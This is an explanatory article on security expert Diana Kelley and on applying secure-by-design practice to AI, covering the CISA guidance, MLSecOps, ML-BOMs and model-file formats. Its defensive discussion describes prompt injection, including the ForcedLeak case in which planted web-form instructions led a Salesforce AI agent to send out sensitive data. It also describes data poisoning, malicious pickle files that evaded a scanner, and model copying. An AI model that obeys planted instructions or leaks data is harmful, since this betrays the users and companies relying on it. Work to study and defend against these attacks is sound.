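# Diana Kelley on building security into AI systems from the start

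## What is secure by design, and who is Diana Kelley?

Diana Kelley is a cybersecurity executive who argues that companies should secure artificial intelligence (AI) systems while they design and build them, not after release. She is the chief information security officer (CISO) at Noma Security and previously held the same post at Protect AI. Both companies sell products for securing AI. Kelley applies to AI a broader approach to software called secure by design, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has promoted since April 2023. Under this approach, manufacturers treat security as a core requirement from the first design decisions and take responsibility for their customers' security.

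### Patching and the alternative to it

Software manufacturers have long released products, waited for someone to find a security hole, and then issued a patch, a small update that closes it. Customers have to install the patch at their own expense, and they stay exposed until they do. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US agency CISA and nine partners called this a "vicious cycle" and asked manufacturers to break it.

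Besides arriving late, a patch usually closes only one hole, and the mistake behind it tends to recur elsewhere in the same product. The October 2023 edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* describes a typical case, in which a manufacturer fixes one place where its program fails to check what a user types, and attackers then find another route through the code that lacks the new check. A design remedy removes the whole class of flaw. For example, SQL injection, an old and common attack on databases, is possible when a program pastes the user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type text that the database executes. A manufacturer can eliminate this flaw by using "parameterized queries" throughout its product, because they send the command and the user's text separately and the database then handles the text only as data.

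The case for design therefore rests on an empirical premise the agencies stated, that a small number of root causes produces a large share of vulnerabilities. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, offered some evidence in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. The research organization MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" software defects in 2007, and she pointed out that ten of them were still on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Engineers had known how to prevent these defects for 17 years, so ignorance can hardly explain why they survived. CISA's explanation, on its *Secure by Design* page, is that the burden falls disproportionately on consumers and small organizations, and away from the producers.

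A manufacturer that follows the approach first assesses the threats its product will face and writes protections into the design. It does threat modeling, which means using a description of the system to work out what could go wrong and what to do about it. It also uses several overlapping protections, known as defense in depth, so that one failure does not compromise the whole system.

Secure by default is the part of secure by design that the customer sees. The manufacturer ships the product with its safest settings switched on and charges nothing extra for them. CISA and its partners compared this to seatbelts, which come with every new car. Many products come with a "hardening guide", a list of steps the customer must take to make the product safe. Many customers never learn that the guide exists, while attackers can read it as a list of weak points. The agencies wanted manufacturers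 to supply a "loosening guide" instead, which starts from a safe product and explains the risk of relaxing each setting.

The agencies conceded that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop. They expected manufacturers to recover the extra cost through lower patching and maintenance costs, but gave no figures for this in April 2023.

### CISA's initiative and its three principles

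CISA published the first edition on April 13, 2023, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The British partner was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Hundreds of people, companies and trade associations sent comments, most often asking for more detail on the guidance's three central principles. The October edition added this detail and had 18 bodies among its authors.

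The first principle is that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. They should judge themselves by whether attackers get into customers' systems, not by how much they spend on security. One example is single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees reach many services through one company login that the employer can protect properly. Some manufacturers charge extra for it, a practice known as the "SSO tax". CISA and its partners asked manufacturers to promise never to charge for security features. Some manufacturers had objected that few customers request such features and that the features cost more to maintain. The agencies replied that many customers do not understand the benefit, that every feature costs something to maintain, and that hardly anyone charges extra for keeping data intact. Kelley also objects to the SSO tax, which was the first thing she raised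 when the trade publication CIO Influence asked her for best practices in online software.

Under the second principle, radical transparency and accountability, manufacturers publish information that they would usually keep private. For instance, they should file a complete public record, including the root cause, for every vulnerability they find. These records go into the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, which gives each known flaw its own identifier. Anyone can then see which classes of flaw a manufacturer keeps producing. The agencies warned against counting a high number of records against a manufacturer, because a company that starts looking harder will find more flaws at first. They also responded to the concern that openness gives attackers a roadmap, saying that attackers already succeed without one.

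The third principle is to lead from the top. Engineers can fix code, but they seldom have the authority to delay a launch or drop a popular feature, so the agencies wanted senior executives to be responsible for security. For example, a publicly traded manufacturer could describe its secure by design program in its financial reports. In support, the October edition quotes the quality expert J. M. Juran, who knew of no company that had achieved leadership in quality without the personal direction of its upper managers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Juran was describing only companies that succeeded, and others may have had committed managers and failed.

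In October 2023, Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the guidelines as voluntary, though observers saw them as a step toward the Biden administration's goal of making manufacturers legally liable for vulnerabilities. Easterly likes to compare the initiative to the car-safety movement that followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The comparison is only partly apt, because in 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set compulsory safety standards for cars, and no such law backs CISA's principles. The agency's own position has also weakened. It has moved its launch announcement, *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches*, into an archive of material that "may not reflect current policy or programs". When President Trump nominated a director for the agency in November 2026,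 the post had been vacant for his entire second term, according to Geller's *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (2026).

### AI as software, and where it differs

In August 2023 CISA extended the argument to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, argued that AI is a type of software system and that its makers should begin with existing security practices. They thought AI engineers had been avoiding those practices and piling up "technical debt", the later work created by shortcuts taken now.

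They made three specific demands. Programs that open AI model files should guard against any attempt by the file to run code, and developers should write those programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of programming error. The AI community should adopt vulnerability identifiers such as CVE numbers, so that everyone who uses a flawed component can tell that they have it. Software bills of materials, which list the components of a product, should cover AI models and whatever those models depend on, including data. People in the field now call such a list a machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM. When somebody discovers that a dataset or model is contaminated, its users can check the list to find out whether they are affected.

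Lai and Spring acknowledged that AI has problems of its own. They mentioned inputs crafted to make a car's vision system misread the road or a security camera miss an object. They also described attacks that recover training data from a finished model, and suggested restricting access to a model as tightly as access to the data behind it. But they ranked these below ordinary security problems. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can break into the computer that runs it, and attackers already know how to do that. Protecting the model is therefore of limited use until the rest of the system is secure.

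This reasoning is sound for a good many attacks. How far it reaches depends on two ways in which AI departs from ordinary software.

An AI model gets its behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. A programmer can fix an ordinary program by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a model's mistakes can't be traced to a single line. Because the model is fitted to the examples, anyone who can alter them can alter its behavior. Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For instance, a spammer who gets enough spam labeled as legitimate mail can teach a filter to let it through.

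A language model also receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to process as a single stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the input that the model follows as an instruction. For example, an AI assistant might follow an instruction in an incoming email to forward the contents of the inbox. Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, but it can't be fixed the same way. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because a database can receive the command and the data separately, and a language model can't. The danger is greater with AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text, because an agent can carry out the planted instruction.

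Developers save trained models as files so that others can load them, and some file formats allow the file to contain code. In a model deserialization attack, the attacker hides malicious code in the file, and it runs when somebody loads the model. The attack does not depend on anything the model has learned, and ordinary secure engineering can deal with it, so the demand about model files was a reasonable place for CISA to start.

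Prompt injection fits the argument much less well, and Lai and Spring did not discuss it. Their ranking assumes that an attacker will find it easier to break into the surrounding system than to manipulate the model. An attacker who can manipulate the model by sending it an email doesn't need to break in. Developers can still follow existing practice and limit what the assistant has permission to do, which reduces the damage but doesn't fix the flaw. CISA and its partners were more guarded in the October 2023 guidance, which applied all three principles to AI but acknowledged that some of the practices might need modification.

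### Kelley's career and commercial interest

Kelley has worked in information technology for more than three decades. In ITSPmagazine's *The Impact of AI*, a podcast interview from her time at Protect AI, she traced her commitment to security to an incident at a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had built the company's network, and the company decided to let customers download patches from a server instead of waiting for disks in the mail. On a Christmas Eve, somebody attacked that server and got onto the network. Kelley and a contractor stayed that night to find the source of the attack, remove it and close the way in. She concluded that people should be able to enjoy the benefits of technology with as little risk as possible, though she added that absolute security does not exist.

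Her interest in AI began at IBM, where she was a global executive security adviser. Her team was training Watson, IBM's question-answering system, for use in cybersecurity. She says this was eight years before the interview, or around 2016. She brings it up to correct people who think AI began with ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies had been running machine-learning models for years by then, and those models needed securing too. She then became cybersecurity field chief technology officer at Microsoft, where she took a particular interest in the ethics of AI.

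Protect AI (2023) announced Kelley's appointment as CISO on June 8, 2023, between CISA's first edition and its post on AI. The company, then based in Seattle, sold security products for AI and promoted MLSecOps, the practice of building security into every stage of making and running machine-learning systems. Kelley ran the company's internal security program and also advocated for MLSecOps. In Silicon Republic's *The role of cybersecurity in AI system development* (2024), she said the best answer to AI's security problems is to "build security into the AI life cycle".

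Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large cybersecurity company, announced on April 28, 2025 that it had agreed to buy Kelley's employer, Protect AI, and it completed the purchase on July 22. Kelley's move to Noma Security was public by August 4, when the news report *Noma Security Strengthens Leadership Team with Key Appointments* (2025) appeared. HumanX's *Diana Kelley*, a speaker page for a September 2026 conference in Amsterdam, still listed her as Noma's CISO.

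Noma is in the same business. In September 2026 it described itself as an enterprise AI and agent security platform in *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026). Its products find the AI systems a company is using, rank their risks, attack them to expose weaknesses and monitor them while they run. Kelley's job there is partly commercial. In the announcement ITDigest published as *Noma Security Names Diana Kelley as CISO, Mavi Grizer as VP*, Noma's chief executive, Niv Braun, called her role "customer-facing", and the company said she would act as a trusted adviser to customers. Protect AI was also open about its commercial aims when it hired Kelley and two other executives. Its president, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, said the company was growing to meet demand, expand its research and "educate the market".

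Since 2023, Kelley has worked for companies that earn more when other companies accept her argument. For example, CISA called for bills of materials that cover models, and the Protect AI platform, as Kelley described it on the podcast, produced them. This does not make her argument wrong, and CISA reached much of it with nothing to sell. But the agency and the vendors disagree about what should follow. CISA and its partners wrote that the industry needs "more secure products, not more security products", and Lai and Spring told AI engineers to start with the practices they already had. Dehghanpisheh spoke of "unique needs and threat elements" in AI, and Kelley, on joining Noma, praised its platform as a "purpose-built foundation" for protecting AI. The more AI differs from other software, the stronger the case for buying a special product to secure it, so her commercial interest bears most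 directly on claims about that difference.

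## Why does Kelley say security must be built into AI from the start?

Kelley's central argument, which she made on the ITSPmagazine podcast, is that security begins with the earliest choices in building an AI system: which models to download, what data to train them on, who trains them and how to label the examples. An attacker can exploit any step before release, whether the company is picking a model, gathering and labeling data, or training the model, and a check on the finished product may miss the damage.

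Suppose a bank is building a fraud detector. It downloads a free model and trains it further on past transactions that its staff have marked as honest or fraudulent. If someone has hidden malicious code in the model file, the code runs when an engineer first opens it, perhaps months before the release review. If a dishonest employee has marked one kind of fraud as honest, the detector learns to let that fraud through. It may still pass its accuracy test, because the bank will probably draw the test cases from the same mislabeled records.

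Training also brings sensitive data into a project early. Kelley came to AI from security, where she had always told programmers to keep real customer data out of development. On the podcast, she said one of the main things she had to learn was that machine-learning engineers often need real data to check that the model fits the cases it will handle. By the time a security team arrives at the end, the project has therefore been using customer records from the beginning.

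Companies were using machine learning long before ChatGPT, so the security risks are older than chatbots and extend beyond them. Kelley's examples on the podcast included drug trials, automated investment advice and email filtering. Attacks on such systems also predate ChatGPT. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, cites researchers who got past a machine-learning malware detector in 2019. It also describes a configuration mistake, reported in 2020, that exposed the private code of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In August 2024 Kelley wrote in *Why LLMs Are Just the Tip of the AI Security Iceberg* that most businesses and government agencies cannot identify the risks in their AI systems, but she gave no figures.

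Kelley also argues that one inspection is not enough because models keep changing. In *MLSecOps*, a January 2025 column for the trade publication SC Media, she wrote that models "are constantly retrained and updated as they ingest new data". This is true of some systems, such as a fraud detector that a bank retrains on each month's transactions. Many models, including most chatbots, stay fixed between releases, and for them the case for early security depends on the choices made before training.

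### MLSecOps from data to monitoring

Kelley's remedy is MLSecOps, which she models on DevSecOps, in which software companies build security checks into the daily routine of writing and releasing code. She teaches it in MLSecOps Foundations, a free video course that Protect AI (2024) launched in September 2024. The course has 20 modules averaging three minutes each, and Protect AI aimed it at business leaders as well as engineers and security staff. Kelley has also taught an *Introduction to MLSecOps* on LinkedIn Learning, and the outline in Class Central's *Introduction to MLSecOps* includes units on who owns each task and how to respond to an incident.

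When Protect AI launched its course, Kelley cited an attack on Ray, a widely used program for running AI workloads, as proof that the threats were "no longer theoretical". Ray accepted commands from anyone who could reach it over the network, because its developer, Anyscale, expected customers to run it only in trusted environments. Requiring a login by default would have stopped most of the intruders. Software engineers have known how to do that for decades, so the attack, though real, is an odd example to use in promoting a new discipline.

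The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of freely shared software, describes the stages more fully in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, which divides the work into nine stages and assigns people to each. At the planning stage, a system architect, an AI engineer and a security engineer identify the likely threats and choose protections. For example, if they forget to limit how many questions one user can ask, an attacker may be able to query the model until they can build a copy of it. The team records the threats and the requirements that follow from them.

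Data engineers then collect and clean the training data. They check where each dataset came from and whether anyone has altered it. To detect changes, they can compute a file's hash, a short string of characters that changes whenever the file does, and compare it with the hash on record. They also record the data's sources and versions. During training, data scientists examine any outside models and code before using them, and they log which data, settings and code produced each version of the model. If the team finds a problem, it can use that log to go back to an earlier version or retrain the model without the bad data.

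Help Net Security's *A CISO's guide to securing AI models*, which Protect AI's *Posts by Diana Kelley* lists among her work, describes release as the final checkpoint before a model enters service. The security team confirms that the developers have documented the model and its components, checks it against the relevant regulations and signs it digitally. The signature lets anyone detect later changes to the file, but it can't show whether the file was clean when it was signed, which is why Kelley wants the earlier checks as well.

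At deployment, engineers write security rules as code, so that a computer can enforce them and withdraw a model that breaks one. Once the model is running, they restrict who can use it and watch for suspicious patterns of requests and for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the training data becomes outdated. These checks produce logs for investigators. If the team retrains the model on new data, they repeat the earlier checks, starting from the data stage.

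OpenSSF puts the security engineer in all nine stages, alongside the specialists, to keep oversight consistent. It says data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security, on average, than traditional software developers. Kelley wrote in SC Media that security, IT and machine-learning teams often work in isolation and leave gaps between them. At Noma, she has said lawyers should share responsibility too, according to TechNadu's *Three Controls To Curb Shadow AI, Impact of Indirect Prompt Injection*.

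OpenSSF lists threats at every stage, which qualifies Kelley's emphasis on the first choices. Attackers can tamper with outside components at every stage except monitoring, and they can try to poison the data each time a team retrains the model. A company that starts carefully removes some risks and makes others easier to handle, but it could still install a corrupted component at deployment.

### What a bill of materials can do

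The most concrete record in Kelley's program is the ML-BOM, which she usually calls an AI-BOM. In TechNewsWorld's *How To Secure AI With MLSecOps*, she said it covers the models and datasets a system depends on, the origin of the training data, the steps that turned the data into a model, and any license problems or vulnerabilities. On the podcast she added who trained each model and where else in the company each dataset has been used.

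Suppose the bank learns that a public dataset of transactions contains poisoned records. With an inventory, it can search for the dataset's name instead of asking every team whether anyone remembers using it. The search would find the models trained on the dataset, the models other teams built from those, and the products that run them. The bank can then take the affected products out of service while it investigates. Deleting the dataset doesn't remove what the models learned from it, so the bank will probably have to retrain them, which is harder than replacing a faulty piece of ordinary software.

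Kelley justified the list by writing that "one cannot secure what one does not know exists". This is sensible, but she claimed too much when she wrote that it covers "known or unknown vulnerabilities", because nobody can list a vulnerability before it is found. The list helps a company act quickly after someone else discovers the problem.

A machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) also depends on what suppliers disclose. Many companies that give away models don't publish full details of their training data, so a customer's ML-BOM may identify the model but leave its data blank. A tool that generates the list automatically, as Protect AI's Radar platform did, doesn't fill that gap. CISA's principle of transparency is more helpful because it puts the duty to disclose on the company that has the information.

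### Scanning a model file or changing its format

Kelley told Silicon Republic in May 2024 that attackers were already hiding malicious operators in AI models. Attackers usually hide them in files saved in pickle, a Python format that many AI developers have used for their models.

A pickle file is a short program for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. When an engineer loads the file, Python follows its instructions one by one. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or filling it with numbers, but one kind can make Python find and run any function on the computer. Legitimate files use this to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use it to run a command that steals passwords or installs a program, and the model may still load and work normally.

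An engineer has to load a model to measure its accuracy, so a release test on a malicious file would set off the attack. This supports Kelley's point about timing, because the file has to be checked before anyone loads it.

In her SC Media column, Kelley recommended scanning model files. A scanner reads a file's instructions without following them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. Protect AI sold scanning and also offered a free scanner. Scanning is vulnerable because attackers can study the scanner. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had put their code at the start of each file and deliberately broken the file after that point. The scanner failed on the damaged files, but Python runs instructions in order, so it ran the malicious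 code before reaching the damage.

Hugging Face developed an alternative format, called safetensors, that contains no instructions. Each file begins with a plain description of the arrays of numbers that make up the model, including their names, sizes and positions, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and has nothing to execute. Adopting the format removes this class of attack, just as parameterized queries remove SQL injection, and it addresses the concern about model files that CISA raised in 2023. Kelley's column doesn't mention this option, perhaps for lack of space, but her employer earned money from the remedy she chose.

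Scanning is still useful. Many older models exist only as pickle files, which a company has to open before it can convert them. Some models also come with separate program files that the user must run, and storing the model's numbers in a safe format doesn't make those programs safe. A company that has switched formats can also use a scanner to reject downloads in the old one. Neither scanning nor a safer format protects against data poisoning, because a poisoned model consists of ordinary numbers. But where a company can choose the format, it should switch to a safe one first and then scan whatever remains.

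### Does early security pay?

In her columns for SC Media and TechNewsWorld, Kelley argues for early security without claiming, as others often do, that a flaw costs 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. The origins of that ratio are weak. The software engineer Barry Boehm published ratios of that size in 1981, based on large projects from the 1970s. In 2001 he and Victor Basili put the ratio for small, less critical systems at about five to one. A popular chart credits similar numbers to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but the programmer Laurent Bossavit traced that citation to notes from a training course and found no study behind them.

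Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on records from 171 software projects and found that problems fixed late did not consistently take much more effort than problems fixed early. That is enough to reject the universal ratio. But the projects all followed the same disciplined method, and the researchers looked at defects in general, so the finding may not hold for a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

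A better reason to expect late fixes to be expensive in machine learning is that a team that discovers bad data after training may have to pay to train the model again. This is an inference from how models work, and the cost will vary widely. Retraining a small fraud detector may take an afternoon, while retraining a large language model can cost many millions of dollars.

The best measurements come from a design change in Google's Android operating system. In 2019, 76% of Android's vulnerabilities were memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't. Google began writing more of its new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these errors, and left most of the old code alone. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't drop simply because other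 kinds of flaw became more common.

Google explains that most of these flaws are in recent code, because engineers find and fix those in older code over time. A company can therefore get much of the benefit without rewriting everything. Google added other protections during the same years, so the new languages may not account for the whole decline, but a fall of this size is hard to explain without them.

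Android's record supports Kelley's case for removing a class of flaw by choosing safer materials. The change of file format is a close parallel. Android's record is much weaker evidence for inventories, audits and scans, which find problems but don't prevent them. It also doesn't show whether early work prevents data poisoning or prompt injection, because AI developers have no equivalent of Rust that rules out those attacks.

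### Deadlines and unforeseen attacks

The most common complaint about building security in early is that it slows developers down. In her 2024 article on the "iceberg", Kelley wrote that MLSecOps works "without interfering with regular business operations and performance". This is hard to believe, since staff must trace their data, review outside models and hold regular audits. Easterly was more candid in her essay for CISA, recalling that securing software was "never easy, cheap, or perfect" even in organizations with large budgets.

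Kelley gave a better answer in 2026 in *Your LLM Has No Idea What It's Doing*, an episode of the security company Alice's podcast, Curiouser & Curiouser. She accepted that nobody wants to hear a security chief call for a delay, and she advised against telling executives that AI is insecure. Instead, the security chief should sit down with the owner of a particular project and work out what the company would lose if somebody abused the system. They can then offer the executives a plan to fix the problem by a certain date. In doing so, they admit that security takes time and ask the business to weigh a short delay against a specific loss.

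Some early choices may even save time, which an audit is unlikely to do. Google reported in November 2025 that Android's engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes written in Rust than changes in its older languages, and had to withdraw the Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and different teams may have written different kinds of code, but it does count against the assumption that safer design always slows development.

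On the same podcast, Kelley described a limit to her approach. In the 1990s, a security team could delay a new web feature to discuss it. Now employees build applications and AI agents every day, often with AI writing the code, and she thinks a checkpoint for each one is "pretty difficult". She recommends keeping track of what people are using and monitoring it continuously. In an interview with Alger (2025), in *Agentic AI*, she similarly told organizations to start with a full inventory of the AI they already use.

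This advice is practical for a company that already uses AI, but it falls short of building security in from the start. Secure by design makes the manufacturer responsible for security, while Kelley is mostly addressing security chiefs whose companies buy AI or assemble it from other people's parts. They can choose their suppliers carefully, but they can't redesign a model they didn't make. Noma sells discovery and monitoring, so Kelley's commercial interest has moved in the same direction as her advice.

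A deeper objection is that designers can't foresee every attack. Palo Alto Networks conceded this in an unsigned series on its blog, which began four months after it completed its purchase of Protect AI and after Kelley had moved to Noma. *The Evolution of AI Security* (2025) says that "secure design principles alone are insufficient". The next installment, *Building Secure AI by Design* (2025), warns that an AI agent may find routes between systems that nobody anticipated. The company proposed defense in depth, with protections at every stage from planning to monitoring.

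Kelley told Alice's podcast that developers can't build reliable controls inside a language model, because the model treats its instructions and an attacker's text as the same kind of input. A harmful prompt might fail a thousand times and succeed on the next attempt. She wants developers to expect the model to fail and to put the controls in the software around it.

Her example was ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma's researchers demonstrated against an AI agent in Salesforce, a service that companies use to store customer records. The researchers planted instructions in a web form, and the agent followed them and sent out sensitive data. Salesforce allowed its pages to contact only approved websites, which should have stopped the data from leaving. But Salesforce had let one approved address expire, and a researcher had bought it. The list was presumably sound when Salesforce wrote it, so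 even a perfect review at the design stage would have missed the problem.

The case also shows that extra layers of protection help when they fail for different reasons. If one protection misses one attack in ten, and a second misses one in ten for unrelated reasons, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If the same weakness defeats both, the second adds nothing. Asking one language model to check another may therefore add little protection, because the same planted text might fool both. A list of approved websites doesn't depend on the text, so clever wording can't defeat it, though somebody has to keep the list up to date.

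## What did governments ask of AI developers, and how did Kelley respond?

In November 2023, Britain's NCSC and America's CISA led 21 other agencies and ministries in issuing *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which applied secure by design to AI in far more detail than CISA's post that August. The signatories came from 18 countries, including every member of the G7, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Lindy Cameron, who then ran the NCSC, had warned in June against leaving security to be retrofitted into AI systems years later, and Kelley gives the same warning. Seventeen companies, universities and research groups contributed to the guidelines, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Protect AI, Kelley's employer at the time.

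### What the guidelines ask at each stage

The guidelines address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or commissions one, and then sells it or uses it under their own name. They cover all machine learning, and CISA stressed that they aren't limited to the most advanced models. A bank that builds its own fraud detector is therefore a provider.

At the design stage, the provider first asks whether the task needs AI. If it does, the provider models the threats to the system and weighs security alongside performance when choosing a model. A simpler model may perform slightly worse but be easier to interpret when something goes wrong. The provider treats any outside model as untrusted code, scanning it and running it in isolation. It also restricts what the AI can do through other software and asks users to opt in to riskier capabilities. An email assistant, for example, might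 draft a message but wait for the user to press "send". Such limits help against prompt injection, which the guidelines mention by name and CISA's August post did not.

Under the guidelines, a provider developing an AI system holds its suppliers to the standards it applies to other software and prepares to switch if an important one falls short. It keeps track of its models, data, prompts and logs, and documents where the training data came from and how the model might fail. According to the guidelines, AI projects are likely to carry a lot of technical debt because developers work quickly and the field has few settled procedures.

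At deployment, the provider has to protect the model from people who try to steal its files or copy it by asking it repeated questions. The provider releases the system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers have permission to attack it as an adversary would. Ideally, the system offers only the safest setting. Because the guidelines treat security incidents as inevitable, the provider should also have a response plan and give customers audit logs at no extra charge.

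Once the system is running, the provider monitors its inputs and outputs and shares what it learns with others. It installs updates automatically by default, as with ordinary software. But a change to a model, its data or its prompts can alter the system's behavior, so the guidelines advise treating a major update as a new version and letting customers try it first.

The guidelines say all this takes "significant resources" but will prevent costly redesigns later. Like CISA's first edition, they give no figures.

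### Why responsibility falls on providers

The guidelines assign responsibility to providers because users usually can't see enough of an AI system, or don't know enough about it, to judge the risks. A company can be both a provider and a user. If a retailer builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from an AI company, the retailer is a provider to its shoppers. But it didn't train the model and can't inspect the training data, so the guidelines also count it as a user. They call for the AI company to take responsibility for the security of both the retailer and its shoppers.

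If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell the people who depend on its product what risk they are accepting and how to use the product safely. This is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap. Nobody knows how to remove prompt injection from a language model, so the AI company can meet the guidelines on that point by warning the retailer, who then has to deal with the problem.

Chris Hughes, chief security adviser at the software security company Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, examined the guidelines in Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development*. He pointed out that people who write and maintain open-source software are not suppliers. They give their work away as is, and a company that uses it can't hold them to any standard. AI developers rely heavily on this software and on free models, so much of the checking falls to the companies that assemble the products.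 Those are largely the companies Kelley addresses, which makes her focus on them easier to defend.

### Kelley's response, and her employer's

Kelley does not seem to have commented publicly on the guidelines in the months after their release. The closest she came was a January 2024 column for SC Media, *A CISO's perspective on how to understand and address AI risk*, in which she told readers that regulation of AI security "is coming". She mentioned the European Union's AI Act, a Canadian bill and President Biden's executive order on AI, but not the guidelines. Her advice was still close to theirs. She recommended early threat modeling, isolation, tight limits on access and monitoring throughout a system's life. She also remarked that a company would be expected to scan a PDF attached to an email, yet few companies scan the models they download. Her advice probably resembles the guidelines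 because most of it was standard security practice before anyone applied it to AI.

Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, took a more definite position. In *Testimony of Ian Swanson* (Swanson, 2023), he told a House subcommittee on December 12 that he supported CISA's three principles but that the agency's guidance could "go deeper" on AI. He spoke for himself and the company, and his statement doesn't mention Kelley. He wanted the government to create a standard for ML-BOMs and to extend a Senate proposal for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. He also said that both makers and consumers of AI "should be required to see, know, and manage their AI risk".

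Swanson asked for more than the guidelines did, because he wanted requirements, and he wanted them to cover customers too. His company, Protect AI, would have gained from both. Its platform produced ML-BOMs, and the company promoted its own bug bounty platform, Huntr, alongside *Securing AI*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast that a CISA official co-hosted. A standard for ML-BOMs could still be worth having, since a list is more useful if every supplier fills it in the same way. The case for requiring customers to scan is weaker, because that would give them back part of the burden that secure by design was supposed to lift.

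### CISA's pledge and AI's own flaws

In May 2024 CISA began asking software companies for public commitments and announced that 68 manufacturers had signed its Secure by Design pledge. The number had passed 250 by the time of a U.S. House hearing later that year. A September 2025 copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by the security company Bright Defense, put the total at 367 in mid-2026.

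Manufacturers that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to make a good-faith effort toward seven goals over the following year. The pledge covers business software, including online services.

| Goal | What the manufacturer works toward |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers logging in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that ship with the same password in every copy |
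| Classes of vulnerability | A large reduction in at least one type of flaw across its products |
| Security patches | More customers installing patches, for example through automatic updates |
| Vulnerability disclosure | A public policy that lets outsiders test its products and report flaws without legal threats |
| Vulnerability records | Prompt CVE records for serious flaws, stating the type of flaw and the product |
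| Evidence of intrusions | Logs that help customers detect and investigate a break-in |

Protect AI signed CISA's pledge, and Kelley publicly backed the decision in "Secure by Design: Why Protect AI Signed CISA's Pledge," published on the company's blog on February 7, 2025. Protect AI's *Posts tagged* page lists six more articles under "secure by design" from that spring, none of which appears on Kelley's author page.

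None of the seven goals mentions AI. The two about logins would protect an AI product as they would any other product, though they don't quite fit the attack on Ray, because Ray had no default password to replace.

The goal on classes of vulnerability comes closest to covering AI-specific flaws. CISA's examples are SQL injection and other familiar programming errors, but each manufacturer chooses its own target. An AI company could choose model deserialization attacks and stop using file formats that can run code. It could hardly make a similar promise about prompt injection. Manufacturers also don't have to choose an AI flaw. Salesforce, which had signed the pledge by September 2025, could have met every goal while leaving its AI agent open to the ForcedLeak attack.

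The disclosure policy could help with AI, provided the company accepts reports about a model's behavior as well as its code. CVE records suit AI less well. The pledge requires them for serious flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are already exploiting, so if a company runs a model on its own servers and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, the weakness may never enter the catalog. The pledge's suggested logs cover settings, logins and access to data, but someone investigating a hijacked AI agent would also want the text the agent read and the actions it took. No goal concerns training data, so the pledge doesn't cover data poisoning unless a manufacturer chooses to include it.

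Kelley's other work at Protect AI dealt with real gaps in the pledge, which the company also sold products to fill. She presented a webinar that Protect AI advertised as covering controls for each phase of AI development, with tools for scanning models and protecting them while they run. The advertisement described these tools as a complement to a company's existing security. Protect AI went further in *Secure by Design for AI*, a promotional page without Kelley's name, which offered to explain why "traditional cybersecurity tools fall short for AI systems".

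OpenAI, Anthropic and Noma, which Kelley had joined by then, were not on the September 2025 list of signers. A company's absence from the list doesn't mean its products are unsafe, and CISA doesn't verify what signers do. But Kelley had publicly explained why one AI security company signed, so it would be interesting to know why Noma hadn't.

### The playbook for sharing incidents

Kelley gave her clearest public support for CISA's work on AI in January 2025, when the agency published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. It also explains what the agency may do with a report. About 150 specialists helped shape the playbook during two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI, in which they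 talked through imaginary incidents.

Axios explained in *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) that any business that runs an AI model in its own applications could be hacked if it doesn't patch newly discovered flaws. If the retailer finds that a certain phrase makes its assistant reveal customers' orders, other businesses using the same model need to know because they may have the same flaw.

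In CISA's press release, Kelley called the playbook "an essential tool" for deploying AI safely and responding quickly to incidents. She said Protect AI would keep supporting the agency's efforts, so that organizations could "implement secure-by-design AI without stifling AI-driven innovation". Although the playbook is mostly about what happens after something has gone wrong, it is relevant to secure design because designers can plan only for attacks they know about, and they can learn about more from shared reports.

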